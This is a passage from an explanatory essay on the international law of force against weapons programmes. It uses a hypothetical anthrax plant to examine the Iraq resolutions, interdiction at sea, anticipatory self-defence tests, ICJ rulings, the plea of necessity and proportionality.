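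Opponents pointed out that paragraph 4 sent any breach to the Council "for assessment", which implies that the Council would judge how serious the breach was. If the Council only had to hold a discussion, a war could lawfully go ahead even if most members opposed it. Goldsmith thought this would reduce the meeting to a formality. He also worried that the evidence of what France had accepted came mainly from American officials, apart from "a couple of telegrams", and that a court might not consider private negotiations at all.

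The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reports the speeches after the vote, which do not resolve the question. The American and British ambassadors both said the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic permission for war. The American ambassador added that nothing in it would stop a state from enforcing UN resolutions itself if the Council failed to act. Mexico said that force required the Council's prior, explicit authorisation. Syria said it had voted in favour after assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to strike Iraq.

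The last premise was the factual claim that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. Goldsmith told Blair that he would need "hard evidence" of this and that the inspectors' views would carry great weight. On the same day, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraqi cooperation had improved and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not years.

In *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, Goldsmith concluded that a second resolution was the safest course. He thought there was a "reasonable case" that force would be lawful without one, but that a court might well disagree. He saw no legal basis for ignoring a veto on the ground that it was unreasonable. Any force would also have to be proportionate to the aim of disarming Iraq, so removing Saddam Hussein could be a means of disarmament but not the objective.

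### The decision and the missing weapons

The armed forces and civil service wanted a plainer answer, and on 13 March Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful. *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, describes how he and the government reached that position. Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches. Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The inquiry could not establish what grounds he had relied on, and the letters did not mention the inspectors' views. The Cabinet never received a written explanation of the conflicting arguments.

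British ministers publicly blamed France, which had threatened to veto a second resolution. But the Iraq Inquiry found that Blair and his foreign secretary had already concluded on 12 March that they had no chance of winning a majority. Bindman recalls in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, who wrote the Chatham House principles, was then a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office and resigned over the decision to go to war.

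Iraq did not have the suspected weapons when it was invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. It found no sign that Iraq had planned a new biological programme after Al Hakam was demolished. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had supplied the main evidence for mobile germ laboratories, later admitted that he had made it up.

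This does not by itself defeat the revival argument, because Iraq could break Resolution 1441 by failing to cooperate even if it had no weapons to hide. It does weaken the claim that the invasion was proportionate, since Iraq no longer had the weapons that the invasion was meant to remove. Chilcot's inquiry declined to rule on whether the war was legal. JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016) reports that the inquiry found there was "no imminent threat" and that ministers had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. Chilcot also said that Britain had been undermining the Council's authority by acting without majority support.

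According to Magi, most states condemned the invasion and rejected the revival argument. The governments that backed the war, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, generally relied on Iraq's breach of the Council's resolutions. They were arguing that the Council had already authorised force, rather than claiming a general right to attack weapons programmes, so even their support is poor evidence that customary law allows preventive force.

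### Resolutions that stop short of force

The Council has since been careful to avoid wording that states could similarly use to justify force. In Resolution 1540 of April 2004, acting under Chapter VII, it required every state to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Britain, one of the sponsors, said in a Council debate before the vote that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

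North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The Council responded with Resolution 1718, which ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and missile programmes and imposed sanctions. North Korea maintained that the treaty no longer bound it, but the Council did not need a treaty breach to impose a binding duty. The Council specified that it was acting under Article 41, which covers sanctions, and did so again in later resolutions that tightened the measures. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed further sanctions.

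Resolution 2118 followed a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. It required Syria to hand over its chemical weapons for destruction, and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals left the country or were destroyed there. If Syria disobeyed, the Council would "impose measures under Chapter VII", but doing so required another vote. When investigators later blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks, Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017.

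The Council tried to get round the veto in its dealings with Iran. It imposed sanctions in four resolutions between 2006 and 2010, and lifted them in Resolution 2231 after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear work. If a party to that deal reported serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This let a permanent member veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes on 19 September, and the UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid.

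None of the restored resolutions authorises force, so snapback could not revive a permission to attack Iran. But the procedure does bear on the argument about Iraq, because it shows that when the Council wanted old measures to return automatically, it wrote a clause specifying who could trigger their return and when. Resolution 687 has no such clause, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two texts were adopted twenty-four years apart.

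### Stopping ships at sea

A government may prefer to intercept the materials for a weapon before they reach the plant. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, so a foreign warship needs that state's consent to board, except in a few cases such as piracy or lack of nationality.

In December 2002 a Spanish frigate working with the US Navy stopped the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea. The ship was flying no flag, so the Spanish could board it to check its nationality. They found fifteen Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles, and the United States let the ship go two days after the boarding. The White House explained that there was authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo, because international law did not prohibit Yemen from buying missiles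 from North Korea.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative five months later. Participating governments agree to help one another search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. More than a hundred governments have endorsed the initiative's principles. Joyner (2008), in *Jus ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation*, notes that John Bolton, the American official most associated with the scheme, defended it as self-defence. The principles do not depend on that claim, because they commit participants to act only within national and international law.

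Participants therefore still need the flag state's consent. The United States has made consent easier to obtain by signing agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, whose flags many merchant ships fly. Under these agreements, American officers may board a suspect ship if the flag state does not answer a request within two hours. North Korea has no such agreement. The Council's 2009 sanctions call on states to inspect suspect North Korean cargo at sea, but only if the flag state consents. A flag state that refuses must order the ship into port. An American draft of September 2017 would have let navies use "all necessary measures" to board listed vessels, but the Council adopted a text without this power.

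The Council can override the flag state. In August 1990 it authorised navies in the Gulf to enforce its embargo on Iraq by halting all shipping to and from the country. Without the Council's authorisation or the flag state's consent, boarding a foreign ship by force is normally illegal, even if a search would have found a weapon.

### Threats that are not imminent

After the Iraq war, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked a panel of former ministers and officials whether the rules on force needed changing. In December 2004 the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change reported that they did not. It said that a state with good arguments and good evidence for preventive military action should take them to the Security Council, which "can authorize such action if it chooses to" (quoted by Joyner). If the Council refuses and the threat is not imminent, the panel reasoned, there is still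 time to negotiate, deter and contain, and to ask again. It thought letting states decide alone was too risky, because allowing one to do so would mean allowing all. Joyner gives the example of India, whose foreign minister said in 2003 that his country had a much better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq.

Critics reply that the veto makes this remedy ineffective. Joyner observes that no state has successfully used the Council to authorise force against such weapons in anticipation of an attack. In 1981, the Council condemned Israel in Resolution 487 for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. Permanent members can also use the veto to protect their allies, as Russia did with Syria. When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly may recommend force under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, but only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression,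 not for a mere threat.

Joyner concludes that the rules on force should become political norms rather than binding law. The failures he describes do not require so large a change. In 2003 the United States and Britain could not win the nine votes they needed for a Council resolution on Iraq, so the veto was not the only obstacle. The Council is also doing part of its job when it hears the evidence and declines to authorise a war.

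The panel's assumption about time is easier to dispute. As with the anthrax plant, an attack can be far off while the chance to prevent it by bombing is about to disappear. The panel would have the government give up that chance and rely on deterrence, sanctions and inspection. Iraq had given up its weapons years before the invasion, which is evidence that this approach can work. But it can also fail, as North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, five of them after the Council ordered it to stop.

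## Self-defence before an attack: what counts as imminent

If the Security Council will not authorise a strike on the anthrax plant, the government that fears it can still claim self-defence, even though the neighbour has not attacked. Whether the claim succeeds depends mainly on how close an attack must be before a state may use force. Some lawyers think a state must wait until the attack begins. At the other extreme, the United States in 2002 claimed a right to act against dangers that might take years to develop.

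Imminence separates anticipatory self-defence from preventive force. The word "pre-emptive" has no settled meaning, so a government that announces a "pre-emptive strike" has not made clear which legal claim it is making. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) uses the word for a category between the two, in which a state acts against concrete preparations that will soon become an attack. *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (O'Connell, 2002) uses it for force against a merely possible attack, which most lawyers call preventive.

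### Waiting for an attack to begin

On the strictest view, a state has no right of self-defence until someone attacks it, because Article 51 preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup, three prominent international lawyers of the twentieth century, held this view. Deeks gives the reasons for it. A state can prove that an attack has happened and would find it hard to invent one, whereas a forecast of another government's behaviour is easy to get wrong or fake. The Charter also gave the Security Council the job of dealing with threats that have not yet become attacks. And if two hostile states may each strike on suspicion, each has a reason to strike first.

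Few defenders of the rule apply it so literally that a navy would have to let enemy bombers approach until the first bomb fell. Brownlie accepted that a state might intercept a hostile fleet on the high seas if the fleet's government had announced that it would attack. O'Connell holds that an armed attack has begun once the enemy is mounting it, even if no forces have crossed the border. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued that the United States could lawfully have attacked the Japanese fleet in 1941 while it was sailing towards Pearl Harbor. O'Connell agrees, provided that the Americans had clear and convincing intelligence that the fleet was under orders to attack.

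She also accepts that a state that has already been attacked may use force to prevent further attacks, if it has convincing evidence that the enemy is planning them. The United States and Britain made this argument over Afghanistan in October 2001. This argument would not justify force against a neighbour that has never attacked.

Article 51 provides that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent right" of self-defence. Opponents of the strict view argue that the word "inherent" preserves the right as it was before 1945, when it covered imminent attacks. O'Connell replies that this gives one word more weight than the whole structure of the Charter, whose drafters meant to restrict force far more than earlier law had. Her reply works well against a right to strike at distant dangers, but less well against a right limited to attacks that are about to happen, because she herself allows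 force before an attack reaches its target. Wilmshurst warns against overstating the gap between the two schools, since many lawyers on the strict side treat advanced preparations as the start of an attack if the enemy has the intent and the capability.

### The *Caroline* and the attack about to happen

The usual test for anticipatory self-defence comes from a British raid on the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. Rebels led by William Lyon Mackenzie were fighting British rule in Canada, partly from American soil, and their American supporters used the ship to carry men and supplies across the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, a British force of about eighty men crossed into New York State, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. The raid killed at least one American.

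The United States protested, and Britain replied that it had acted in self-defence. In April 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's force also had to be neither unreasonable nor excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. He regretted that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster let the matter drop.

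The incident is an awkward precedent because the rebels had already taken up arms, so Britain was trying to prevent further attacks rather than a first one. In 1837 states could also still lawfully go to war for reasons of policy. Webster's formula gets its authority mostly from its later use. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal applied it in rejecting Germany's claim to have invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing.

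Britain, Israel and the United States have all invoked anticipatory self-defence. Secretary-General Kofi Annan endorsed it in 2005, writing that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats, though the General Assembly did not take up the point at its summit that September. Deeks considers the strict view a minority position today. That is probably true among Western governments and scholars, but the Non-Aligned Movement, to which most UN members belong, has said that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be reinterpreted.

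The best argument for anticipatory self-defence is that no government would obey a law that required it to accept a devastating first blow it could have stopped. The American lawyer Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, points out that requiring a specific attack to be close at hand gives peaceful measures more time to work than looser tests do. It also makes mistakes less likely, because an adversary's real intentions are usually clearer by then.

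Clear examples of self-defence before an attack are rare. Lawyers most often cite June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. UN members criticised Israel very little. O'Connell objects that the evidence of an impending Egyptian attack turned out to be weak. She cites a 1968 report that Yitzhak Rabin, who had commanded Israel's forces, did not think Egypt's president had wanted war. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* adds that in nearly every case where a state has claimed self-defence against a future attack, the same enemy had already attacked it. There is therefore little state practice to show what the law allows against a state that has not yet attacked anyone.

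### The last window of opportunity

Webster's formula is hard to satisfy. The political scientist Michael Doyle found almost no use of force in history that met it. *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* (Schmitt, 2003) argues that a narrow reading may have suited the nineteenth century, but that a modern attacker can inflict a crippling blow almost instantly and terrorists can hide until they strike. Schmitt proposes that a state may use force if an attack is almost certain, the potential attacker has "irrevocably committed itself to attack", and the state is in the "last possible window of opportunity" to defend itself effectively.

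This window may close long before the attack. For example, a state's only chance to hit a terrorist group before its members scatter might come weeks before the planned attack. Schmitt also concludes that a weak state may act earlier than a strong one against the same threat, because the weak state runs out of other options sooner.

Later versions of the test are looser. Deeks, drawing on a 2008 article by Schmitt, says it requires an adversary to have the intent and the capacity to attack. These conditions are easier to meet than irrevocable commitment, since a government can own a weapon and want to use it without having decided to do so. In Deeks's example, a state with concrete intelligence that another country is about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists might lawfully bomb the storage site, but a general fear that the country might someday hand them over would not be enough.

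Just Security reaches a similar result by rereading the *Caroline* letters. On this reading, Webster's adjectives describe the need for self-defence, so the need to act must be imminent, but the attack itself may be further off. The article quotes the international lawyers Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, who argue that if a threat is probable and severe enough, its distance in time should not rule out force that is otherwise necessary and proportionate. They accept that distance still matters in practice, because a remote attack is harder to predict and leaves more time to try alternatives to force.

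The disagreement is older than the Charter. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch founder of modern international law, wrote in 1625 that one may not kill a man merely for plotting an attack if there is another way to avoid the danger, because delay often brings remedies and lucky accidents. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that a state's right to forestall a danger grows with the danger's probability and seriousness, and that the state need not wait until its destruction is inevitable. Schmitt quotes both, but his test is closer to Vattel's.

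Two sets of principles set out what a government should consider besides timing. In the Chatham House Principles of 2005, Wilmshurst asks how grave the attack would be, whether the attacker has the weapon or only its components, and whether the attack is likely to come without warning. She adds the victim's geography, the attacker's record and the risk of misjudging the danger. She considers force lawful only if further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself effectively, a situation she calls "irreversible emergency", and she still rules out force to stop a threat from emerging. The principles are influential but not binding. They came out of discussions among British academics and practitioners, not all of whom necessarily agreed with the result.

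Daniel Bethlehem, who took part in those discussions and later became the British Foreign Office's legal adviser, published his own principles in 2012. He lists five factors:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- its likely scale and the harm it would cause
- whether the state will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

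Bethlehem added that an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, provided there is a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, adopted the five factors almost word for word in 2016.

Bethlehem wrote his principles for attacks by terrorists and other armed groups, so a government cannot simply apply them to another state's weapons plant. A group such as al-Qaeda has shown by its attacks that it will strike again if it can. The neighbour with the anthrax plant has no such record, so the factor about a continuing pattern of attacks would count against striking the plant.

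### The American doctrine of 2002

In September 2002, a year after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush's administration published a new National Security Strategy. The strategy said that lawyers had traditionally looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such as mobilising armies. It did not reject imminence outright, but said the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning. It also described deterrence as less reliable against leaders willing to gamble with their people's lives. The greater the threat, it argued, the stronger the case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack.

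The strategy went further. It called for stopping hostile states before they could threaten or use such weapons, and for acting against dangers "before they are fully formed". That leaves very little of the imminence requirement, because a state that cannot yet attack is not about to attack.

In October 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a broader view of self-defence than Schmitt's test, which requires that an attack be nearly certain and that the chance to prevent it be about to pass. According to Just Security, the office advised that war with Iraq could be lawful self-defence even if the probability of an Iraqi attack with these weapons was "relatively low", and even without information that the United States was about to lose its chance to prevent one.

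The government was more careful in public. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that October that cases justifying pre-emptive action would always be few and that the risks of waiting had to far outweigh those of acting. The administration used the doctrine in its political case for invading Iraq, but Deeks notes that its legal case in 2003 rested on Security Council resolutions. The National Security Strategy of 2010 did not discuss using force before an attack. This record does little to show that the United States established a new right.

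Wilmshurst also objects that uses of the doctrine cannot be checked later, because once a state has destroyed a threat that had not yet taken shape, nobody can establish whether an attack would have followed.

In *“Imminence” Is the Wrong Standard for Iran*, Feith (2026), who was a senior Pentagon official in the Bush administration, argues for replacing imminence with "unacceptable risk". He asks when the attack on Pearl Harbor or those of 11 September became imminent, and argues that no intelligence expert can settle such questions. He thinks the president must judge whether a danger is grave enough and whether anything short of war would reduce it.

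Feith is right that imminence is rarely a precise fact. But he takes it to mean that an attack is only moments away, which is a narrower definition than Schmitt's or Wilmshurst's. His own standard would not work as a legal limit, because every government could decide for itself which risks it was unwilling to accept.

### What the International Court of Justice has decided

The International Court of Justice has never ruled on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack. In the Nicaragua case, it noted that both sides had argued only about attacks that had already occurred, and it expressed no view on imminent ones.

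The International Court of Justice came closer to the issue in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had sent troops into eastern Congo, with the Congolese government's consent, to fight rebels who were raiding across the border. The court found that Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August 1998. Ugandan forces stayed and advanced much deeper into the country. Uganda claimed to have acted in self-defence from 11 September, when its high command adopted a document setting out the aims of Operation Safe Haven.

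The document listed five aims, including denying Sudan the chance to use Congo against Uganda and guarding against "irresponsible threats of invasion". Only one aim, neutralising Ugandan rebels who had received help from Congo and Sudan, was a response to something that had already happened. The court called the needs described in the document "essentially preventative" and found that the operation's objectives did not fit the concept of self-defence. It added that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council.

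These remarks leave very little room for preventive force. But the court again did not rule on anticipatory self-defence against imminent attacks, because Uganda insisted that it was responding to past ones. Uganda lost largely because it could not show that Congo was responsible for the rebels' raids.

The International Court of Justice has also considered whether a state can threaten others simply by owning nuclear weapons. Its advisory opinion (1996, para. 47) begins with the general rule that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if that use of force would itself be illegal. The rule also applies to the government that fears the anthrax plant, which may not threaten to bomb it if the bombing would be unlawful.

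In paragraph 48, the court considered the argument that possessing nuclear weapons is itself an unlawful threat. It accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if this readiness is credible. But it held that this is an unlawful threat only if the use the owner has in mind would be aggressive, or would be defensive but bound to be unnecessary or disproportionate. O'Connell reads the opinion as holding that customary law generally allows possession of nuclear weapons. The court, however, refused to treat possession as a threat in every case but did not declare it lawful.

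Biological weapons may be easier to classify as a threat. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its parties from possessing them, as the International Court of Justice noted in the same opinion, and customary law forbids any state to use them. A government that announced it was ready to use anthrax, even only in self-defence, would therefore arguably be making an unlawful threat. A secret stockpile is harder to classify as a threat because its owner has announced nothing. Even an unlawful threat is not an armed attack, so other states could not respond with force on that ground alone.

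### Whether weapons of mass destruction justify a looser test

Many who would relax the imminence requirement would do so only for weapons of mass destruction. They argue that a state may strike earlier against these weapons than against an ordinary army because the programme is hidden, an attack would be catastrophic and come with little warning, and a state that waits will be unable to defend itself.

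The potential scale of the harm is the least disputed factor. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later sat on the International Court of Justice, argues that it can make an attack count as imminent when a conventional attack equally far in the future would not. But a severe harm may still be very unlikely. If a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack that kills five million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths, probably far more than a raid on the plant would cause. If that calculation were enough to justify force, a state could bomb almost any hostile country that was developing such a weapon, even though in 999 cases out of a thousand no attack would have followed.

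The claim about short warning is true of the attack itself. A missile can arrive within minutes, and the victims of a biological attack may learn of it only when they fall ill. But building the weapon usually takes years, and other governments can use that time to press for inspections or impose sanctions. Deeks adds that satellites and drones can now watch a suspected site for days or weeks, which may make it safer to wait. Such surveillance is more useful for missile sites than for biological weapons plants, which resemble vaccine factories.

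Secrecy makes waiting more dangerous, because a government may overlook a plant, as the coalition did with Al Hakam in 1991, or fail to notice when its neighbour moves from growing bacteria to filling bombs. But secrecy also makes it harder to know whether a weapon exists, as in Iraq in 2003. A looser test of imminence would give states more freedom to act in the cases where they are most likely to be wrong.

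The last premise matters most. Once the neighbour has moved its bombs to scattered bunkers, an air force may be unable to destroy them, and no army can intercept a cloud of spores. But a state that has missed its last chance to destroy a weapon may still be able to prevent its use. The owner may fear retaliation or have built the weapon only to deter others, and its government may change. The Soviet Union, for example, never attacked the West with its biological weapons. Supporters of a looser test reply that reckless leaders are harder to deter, and terrorists harder still. That may justify acting against a particular leader whose intentions are known, but it does not show that everyone who builds such a weapon will use it.

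Rivals could also use any new rule. O'Connell argues that the United States has historically opposed a right of pre-emptive self-defence partly because it does not want other countries to have one. In 2012 a Russian general threatened pre-emptive force against missile-defence sites in Poland, according to Deeks. If the neighbour learned that bombers were preparing to destroy its plant, it too could use the rule, claiming to face a much more immediate attack than the one its enemy feared. It might even use its first weapons early rather than lose them, a danger that critics of the American doctrine raised in 2002.

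These objections are compatible with treating the gravity of an attack as one factor among several, as Wilmshurst does, but they count heavily against letting gravity replace evidence that someone intends to attack. Deeks thinks the law may nevertheless be shifting. She points out that the Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but that the reaction was muted when Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. She accepts that one case cannot prove a change.

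### One plant at five stages

The differences between the tests are easier to see if we follow the neighbour's programme all the way to an attack. Its scientists first study anthrax as a weapon. The plant then grows the bacteria in bulk, and workers fill bombs and store them. Later, the country's leaders secretly decide to attack in a month. Finally, they order the air force to launch, and crews begin loading the aircraft. The table assumes that the neighbour has attacked nobody before and that the other conditions of self-defence, such as the lack of a peaceful alternative, are met.

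| Stage | Attack must have begun | Attack must be about to happen | Last window (2003 version) | US strategy of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No | No | No | Arguably |
| Production | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filled weapons | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decision to attack | No | Not while the attack is weeks away | Yes, if the decision is irrevocable and no later chance will come | Yes |
| Launch order | Yes, once forces are carrying it out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

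A literal reading of Article 51 would move the first column later still, to the moment the aircraft attacked. The looser version of the last-window test, which requires intent and capacity, could allow a strike on the filled bombs if the government had good evidence that the neighbour meant to use them. The Chatham House factors could also allow this, because they give weight to a finished weapon, a catastrophic attack and a lack of warning. Neither approach would allow a strike merely because the bombs existed.

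An outside government can detect some of these stages much more easily than others. It may find the plant or photograph the bomb store, but it is unlikely to overhear the decision to attack. By the time it detects the launch order, it may have only minutes to respond. Governments therefore have a strong incentive to treat filled weapons, or even production, as proof that the decision to attack has been made or soon will be.

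States also have a military reason to strike early, when the legal case for doing so is weakest. An unfinished plant is a single fixed target, so it is likely to be easier to strike than finished bombs, which may be scattered and could release their contents if hit.

Suppose the plant has just begun production and tonight is the last chance to destroy it. Schmitt's 2003 test would still forbid the raid, because the neighbour has not committed itself to an attack. Akande and Liefländer's approach might permit it, but only if the government could show that an attack was sufficiently probable, and the plant alone would not be enough evidence of that.

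## Necessity, proportionality and proof

Suppose a government has good evidence that its neighbour is about to attack with anthrax. It may bomb the plant that makes the anthrax only if nothing short of force would stop the attack, and it may use no more force than stopping the attack requires. If anyone challenges the raid afterwards, the government will have to prove the facts it relied on.

### When peaceful means have run out

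Lawyers use the word "necessity" for two different rules. As a condition of self-defence, necessity means that a state may use force only when peaceful means would not stop the attack. A "state of necessity" is a plea that a government can make to excuse a breach of the law when it has no right of self-defence.

Wilmshurst writes that a state acting in self-defence must have exhausted peaceful means, unless they are unavailable. The test is whether any practical step other than force would be likely to work. A government need not open talks while its neighbour is loading bombs onto aircraft. Sanctions that take a year to work would also be useless against an attack due next week, but they may be adequate against a plant that cannot produce anything for another year.

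Necessity overlaps with imminence, since an attack that is about to happen leaves no time for anything but force. Wilmshurst considers whether imminence is just a part of necessity, but keeps it as an extra requirement because force before an attack is at the limit of an already exceptional right. If imminence were only a part of necessity, a government could bomb a weapons plant years before any attack, once diplomacy had failed and its last chance to strike was passing. Under a separate imminence requirement, the attack it feared would also have to be imminent.

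The threatened government makes the first judgement about necessity, but a court may later overrule it. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice (2003) considered American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy wrecked two platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, and the navy attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States asked the court to give "a measure of discretion" to states acting in good faith to protect their security. The court refused, calling the requirement of necessity "strict and objective".

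The judges found no evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms before attacking them, though it had complained repeatedly about mines and attacks on neutral ships. US forces had also attacked one platform merely as a "target of opportunity". The court took both facts as signs that destroying the platforms had not been necessary. By the same reasoning, a government that has never asked its neighbour about the anthrax plant will struggle to argue that bombing it was necessary. Critics raised a similar objection in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran two days before a scheduled round of nuclear talks.

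The law is less clear when a government makes an honest mistake. Wilmshurst says that a state can assess necessity only on the facts available at the time. That seems fair when the issue is whether diplomacy looked hopeless. But in *Oil Platforms* the court asked whether Iran had in fact attacked the United States, not whether American officials had good reason to think so. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility also do not list honest mistake among the circumstances that excuse a breach.

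### The plea of a state of necessity

A government that cannot show self-defence might plead a state of necessity instead. Article 25 of the commission's articles says that a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets all of these conditions:

- The act protects an essential interest. Saving a population from anthrax clearly qualifies.
- The interest faces a grave and imminent peril.
- The act is the only way to protect it. If inspections would also work, the plea fails, even if bombing is quicker.
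- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
- The state has not contributed to the situation. A government that had threatened its neighbour with invasion might have helped to cause the weapons programme it now fears.
- The obligation that the state is breaking does not itself rule out the plea.

The International Court of Justice explained the word "imminent" in a 1997 case about a Danube dam project that Hungary had abandoned because it feared environmental damage. The court said a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but Hungary could not show that. The government that fears the anthrax plant likewise cannot show that the weapon would ever be used.

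The commission's example of the plea of necessity is Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast, and the bombing was not an attack on another state.

Lawyers disagree about whether a plea of necessity makes an act lawful or only excuses it. *Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* illustrates the difference with an emergency driver. The law could permit the driver to speed, or it could keep the speed limit for everyone and spare the driver from prosecution. Vidmar, in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, prefers a strong rule with excuses weighed case by case, because more people are likely to break a relaxed one. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to pay compensation, and it must obey the rule again as soon as the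 peril has passed.

For a government that wants to bomb a weapons plant, the main obstacle is Article 26, under which no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Some writers think limited force might be exempt, relying on a 1980 report by the commission that left it unclear whether every illegal use of force breaches a peremptory norm, or only aggression. *On Necessity as a Legal Basis in Counter-Terrorism Operations* (Kajtár, 2021) describes several versions of this argument before rejecting it. John-Alex Romano, for example, would allow the plea to excuse force against armed groups because of the danger from weapons of mass destruction, and Maria Agius would allow it for limited operations to rescue citizens abroad.

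The plea of necessity appeals to these writers partly because it does not require the other state to have attacked anyone. *State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings* argues that the plea is a more coherent basis for using force against an armed group on another state's territory. But even sympathetic writers limit it. Laursen thinks it may suit what he calls "new" terrorism, but that imminence would still be a problem for pre-emptive strikes. *The plea of "necessity" in international legal discourse* (Johnstone, 2004) accepts it for humanitarian intervention but rejects it for counter-terrorism.

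Kajtár replies that the same 1980 report described the duty to refrain from "any forcible violation" of another state's territorial integrity as peremptory beyond doubt. He also argues that even if the ban on force were an ordinary rule, Article 25 would not apply, because it excludes rules that already deal with emergencies, and the Charter deals with them through self-defence and the Security Council. This second objection is better, because the limits in Article 51 would mean very little if a state could bomb its neighbour on a plea of necessity without showing an armed attack.

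States have almost never made the plea. Kajtár counts two cases since 1945, both by Belgium, for its intervention in Congo in 1960 and for the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Yugoslavia took Belgium to the International Court of Justice over the bombing, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the plea.

The minority argument is strongest for an operation that harms almost nobody, such as a brief landing to collect a soil sample. It probably would not cover bombing the anthrax plant, which would count as aggression.

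### How much force is proportionate

Proportionality in self-defence compares the force used with the attack it is meant to stop. A state that has lost ten soldiers in a raid may kill more than ten attackers if that is necessary to end the raid. Once the raid is over and no other is coming, it may not kill anyone in retaliation. Wilmshurst explains that matching the harm already suffered would sometimes turn self-defence into punishment and sometimes leave the victim with too little force to repel the attack.

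At the International Law Commission's *1620th meeting* (1980), one member said that the question of proportionality did not arise when a state was defending itself against an armed attack. He observed that aggressors often suffered more harm than they had meant to inflict. The International Court of Justice has since treated proportionality as a firm rule of customary law.

In *Oil Platforms*, the court considered the whole of Operation Praying Mantis, the American operation of April 1988, which also destroyed two Iranian frigates. It found the operation disproportionate to the mining of one warship that had not sunk or lost any of its crew. The court seems to have compared the response with past harm, an approach Wilmshurst rejects. The finding is easier to defend on the ground that, after a single mine explosion, there was little left of the attack to stop. The court thought the smaller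 American attack of October 1987 might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

Wilmshurst mentions a second limit, that the physical and economic consequences of the force must not be excessive compared with the harm expected from the attack. An anthrax attack on a city could kill so many people that this limit alone would allow very heavy bombing, so the requirement to use no more force than the attack calls for matters more.

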